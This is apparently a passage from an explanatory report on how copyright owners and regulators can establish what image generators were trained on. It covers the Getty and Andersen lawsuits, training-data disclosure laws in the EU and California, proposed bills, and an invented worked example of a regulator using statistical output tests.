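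Watermarks were the most successful part of Getty's case. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025) reports that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found a handful of infringing images, most with the mark of iStock, a Getty subsidiary, and only one with Getty's own. Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) describes the infringement as limited and historic, since it concerned certain versions of the model.

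According to Mondaq's *Getty Image Loses Copyright Infringement Claim Against Stability AI*, the judge held Stability AI responsible for the watermarks in the output, rather than the user who typed the prompt, because the company had ultimate control over the training datasets. Getty did not have to show which photographs the model had learned the mark from, because trade mark law protects customers from confusion about who made something.

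Getty dropped the training claim during the trial because there was too little evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, according to Katten's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. No output test could have supplied that evidence, because a generated picture can show what a model learned but not where it was trained. Getty would have needed records or witnesses to show where the computers and the developers were.

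Getty also withdrew its claim that outputs were copies, after it emerged that Stability AI had blocked the prompts that had allegedly produced them. A company may change its service before a court can examine it, so an owner who finds a copy should immediately save the file, prompt, date and model version.

Getty's remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge rejected this claim because the model's parameters do not store the pictures. She did accept that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on datasets that included Getty's images, so no membership test was needed to show that.

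The judge allowed Getty to appeal, calling the question in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* novel and important. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previews the Court of Appeal hearing, due in November 2026. Her order also records that Getty had withdrawn its main copyright claims and that the court had not decided them, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The judgment therefore does not establish that training on copyrighted pictures is lawful in the United Kingdom.

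Getty is also suing Stability AI in California. *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026) reports that Judge Trina Thompson let most of that case go ahead in April 2026. *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) gives a trial date of 18 January 2028.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

In January 2023, a group of artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, and the case now also includes Runway, which helped develop Stable Diffusion. Their evidence about training came mainly from LAION, which publishes the web addresses and captions of the pictures in its collections. Artists could search these for their own work without generating any images, but they then had to show that each company had used LAION.

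Webster found in 2023 that Midjourney version 4 reproduced some of the same web pictures as Stable Diffusion, which suggested that their training data overlapped but not that they shared a dataset. The parties' joint letter, *Discovery Dispute Midjourney filtering of data* (2025), quotes Midjourney's later written answer that it "filtered data from the LAION-400M and LAION-5B datasets" to prepare pictures for training.

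This still does not show that Midjourney trained on every picture in LAION, because the filters removed some of them. In the letter, the artists asked the court to make Midjourney name each filter and explain which pictures it kept or discarded. They argued that a filter concerning watermarks helped Midjourney identify copyrighted works and train on them anyway. Midjourney called this "exactly wrong". The parties redacted the passages that explain what the filter did, so an outsider cannot tell who is right. Outputs would not settle the dispute either, since a model that draws no watermarks may still have trained on watermarked pictures.

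Midjourney's documents also distinguish between filters for pre-training and for fine-tuning in version 5, so an artist's picture could have passed one and not the other. Searching the filtered sets would show whether it did. By 13 January 2026, Midjourney had reported that it had substantially finished giving the artists its relevant training data on hard drives, along with 4,944 documents, according to the *Andersen v Stability AI Joint Case Man Statement* (2026).

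"Relevant" here means the data from LAION. The artists had asked for all of Midjourney's datasets, but *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) denied the request because their copyright claims covered only copying from LAION. The hard drives would therefore not include pictures that Midjourney collected elsewhere. The studios' order has no such limit, so it is a much better source on what versions 4 to 8 were trained on.

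Outputs may matter more to the argument that the model itself is an infringing copy, which Judge William Orrick allowed the artists to make in August 2024. According to JIPEL, a New York University law journal, this argument depends on whether the AI systems contain the works in some form, which the judge will consider at summary judgment, when a court can decide claims without a trial. A close reproduction is direct evidence that a model retains a work, whereas the training files show only that the model was trained on it. Few artists could obtain such a reproduction, since even large searches with the right captions find few copies.

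PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that opening expert reports in the case are due on 8 December 2026. The hearing on summary judgment, and on whether the artists can represent a larger class, is on 29 September 2027. The case has no trial date.

### The Midjourney artist lists

The artists also allege that Midjourney published a list of artists, including several of them, whose styles its models could imitate. Press reports counted about 4,700 names in the version attached to the complaint. In early 2024, a spreadsheet linked to Midjourney, with about 16,000 names, also spread online. The word "leaked" fits the spreadsheet better than the first list, which the artists say the company released itself.

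These lists name styles and do not identify any training pictures, though headlines often presented them as records of what Midjourney had trained on. They suggest that Midjourney expected its models to respond to those names, and a model usually learns a name from captions that contain it. However, some names may have been suggestions that the company never acted on.

Outputs can add to this evidence. If adding a living illustrator's name to a prompt reliably produces images in a recognisable imitation of their style, the training data probably included a fair number of pictures captioned with that name. Verma and colleagues measured how many such pictures Stable Diffusion needed, but nobody has done so for Midjourney. The illustrator would still need the training files to find out which pictures Midjourney used.

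The plaintiffs use the lists to support claims about names and styles under the Lanham Act, the American trade mark law. In her June 2025 order, Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros wrote that Midjourney's training data has no bearing on one of these claims, that the list falsely implied the artists' endorsement.

### What disclosure laws require

Most artists cannot afford a four-year lawsuit. Disclosure laws give them some information without one, but far less than the studios will receive.

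In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then. The Commission's template covers the names of large public datasets, the period of any web crawling, and the most important scraped domains, meaning the top 10% by amount of content, or fewer for small companies. It also covers licensed, user and synthetic data, but does not require a list of individual works.

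The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model through an interface or other technical means. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act's introductory text rules out checking the training data work by work for copyright compliance, so an illustrator cannot expect the Commission to check whether a particular drawing was used.

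California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of items, and whether the data includes copyrighted material. A developer can comply on the last point by answering "yes", without naming any copyright owner. The law sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

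Lawmakers have proposed stronger rules. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would let copyright owners obtain a subpoena for the relevant records if they believe in good faith that a developer used their work. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would have courts presume that a developer used a work once some evidence makes this likely.

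| Law or proposal | Who gets the information | Detail required | If the developer does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | the public | large public datasets, top scraped domains, other types of data | a fine from the Commission |
| California AB 2013 | the public | general description of the datasets and their sources | no specific penalty |
| TRAIN Act (proposed) | the copyright owner | records that identify the owner's works in the training data | the court presumes that the developer copied the work |
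| French bill (proposed) | no one directly | none | the court presumes use unless the developer disproves it |

Output evidence would be more useful under the two proposals than it is now. Under the TRAIN Act, an artist could use a close match or a test on a whole portfolio to support a good-faith belief that their work was used in training. The French bill lists a system's outputs among the things that can indicate a work was likely used.

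The argument for presuming that a picture was used in training is that the developer can search its files and the artist cannot. But a developer that never used the picture may be unable to prove it, particularly if it is small and kept poor records. The size of this problem depends on what triggers the presumption. Many innocent developers would have to defend themselves if a court accepted single-picture results from a test as error-prone as SD-MIA, but few would if it required a near-exact copy of a distinctive picture.

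### How a regulator could use output tests

A regulator with the power to demand records can use an output test to decide which records to ask for, and does not need the test as proof.

*Choosing whom to question.* A regulator cannot inspect every company's files, but it can send the same few thousand prompts to every image service and look for agency watermarks, near-copies of film frames and repeated product templates. This will probably produce some false alarms, which are tolerable at this stage because a flagged company gets a letter, not a fine. A clean result should not exempt a company from questions, because most training pictures leave no visible copy.

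Output tests are best at finding omissions in a training-data summary when the summary makes a definite claim. If a company states that it licensed every picture, a generated image with another agency's watermark is a reason to ask questions. Almost no output could contradict OpenAI's phrase "information publicly available on the internet". A photographer's small website may be missing from a summary because the template only requires the top 10% of domains. If a summary leaves out a required list altogether, readers can see that without a test.

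If the regulator collected pictures from the model while auditing its files, it could later use a detector such as FARE to check whether the service had switched to another model. If the detector repeatedly flagged a change, that would justify asking the company for its version history and records of the new model's training data.

### When a test contradicts a summary

In this invented case, a company reports in its European summary that it trained its generator only on pictures licensed from two named libraries and scraped nothing from the web. A press agency that has never supplied either library suspects that its photographs were used too. The Commission's staff decide to test the agency's photographs as a set.

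They take 600 published photographs and 600 unpublished ones from the same assignments, and apply a caption-rewording test like SD-MIA. With 40 generated pictures per photograph, this takes 48,000 pictures. The published photographs score 0.20 standard deviations higher on average, in the direction that suggests training. The standard error of that gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{600} + \frac{1}{600}} \approx 0.058$$

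so the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in 3,800 tries.

The published photographs may also score higher because editors choose the best ones. The staff therefore run the same test on an older public model whose training data they can search, after confirming that none of the agency's pictures are in it. The published photographs score 0.08 higher there too, which leaves only 0.12 of the original gap as possible evidence of training. Because both gaps are uncertain, that figure has a standard error of about 0.082. Chance would produce a result like this about 7% of the time, so the staff should not accuse anyone on this evidence.

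The staff repeat the test with 2,400 photographs in each group, which takes 384,000 generated pictures across the two models. If the gaps stay the same, the difference between them is 2.9 standard errors, and one at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 600. This is good evidence that the model responds unusually to the agency's published pictures, although the two models may also react differently to the editors' choices. The summary could still be accurate, and the staff would need records to tell the explanations apart.

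| Possible explanation | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| The company downloaded the pictures from the agency's website | the company's download records, the agency's server logs, a search of the training files |
| Photographers also sold the same pictures to one of the two libraries | the libraries' contracts and file lists |
| A library accepted AI-generated pictures from a model trained on the agency's work | upload records and labels for synthetic pictures |
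| The company fine-tuned another developer's model | records of the parameters from which training started |
| The service now runs a different model from the one in the summary | the version history and pictures saved from the earlier model |

The explanations have different legal consequences. If photographers sold their pictures twice, the summary is correct. If the company built on another developer's model, the AI Act limits its duty to its own changes, so the missing information may belong in someone else's summary. If the company trained on AI-generated pictures, the question would be whether it should have reported them as synthetic data.

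The agency can check its own server logs without the company's help. If they show the company's crawler collecting thousands of photographs, the company's statement that it scraped nothing is probably false. But the logs would not prove that the company trained on the photographs, because it may have discarded them.

The Commission should therefore ask for the same kind of material that Midjourney has to give the studios: every storage location, a manifest, the captions, and a signed statement that the material is complete, from someone the Commission can question. It can then search the files for the 2,400 published photographs, including resized and cropped copies. If the company's answers are insufficient, the Commission can seek access to the model, which would allow stronger tests, such as CDI, that use the model's noise predictions.

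If the search finds the photographs and records showing that the company scraped and trained on them, the Commission no longer needs the test. Before imposing a fine, it must still establish that the company broke the rule intentionally or negligently, and let the company respond to the preliminary findings. If the company refuses to supply the records, or supplies misleading ones, the Commission can fine it for that instead. If the files are complete and contain none of the photographs, the Commission should drop the accusation, even though the test result had only a one in 600 chance of being a coincidence.
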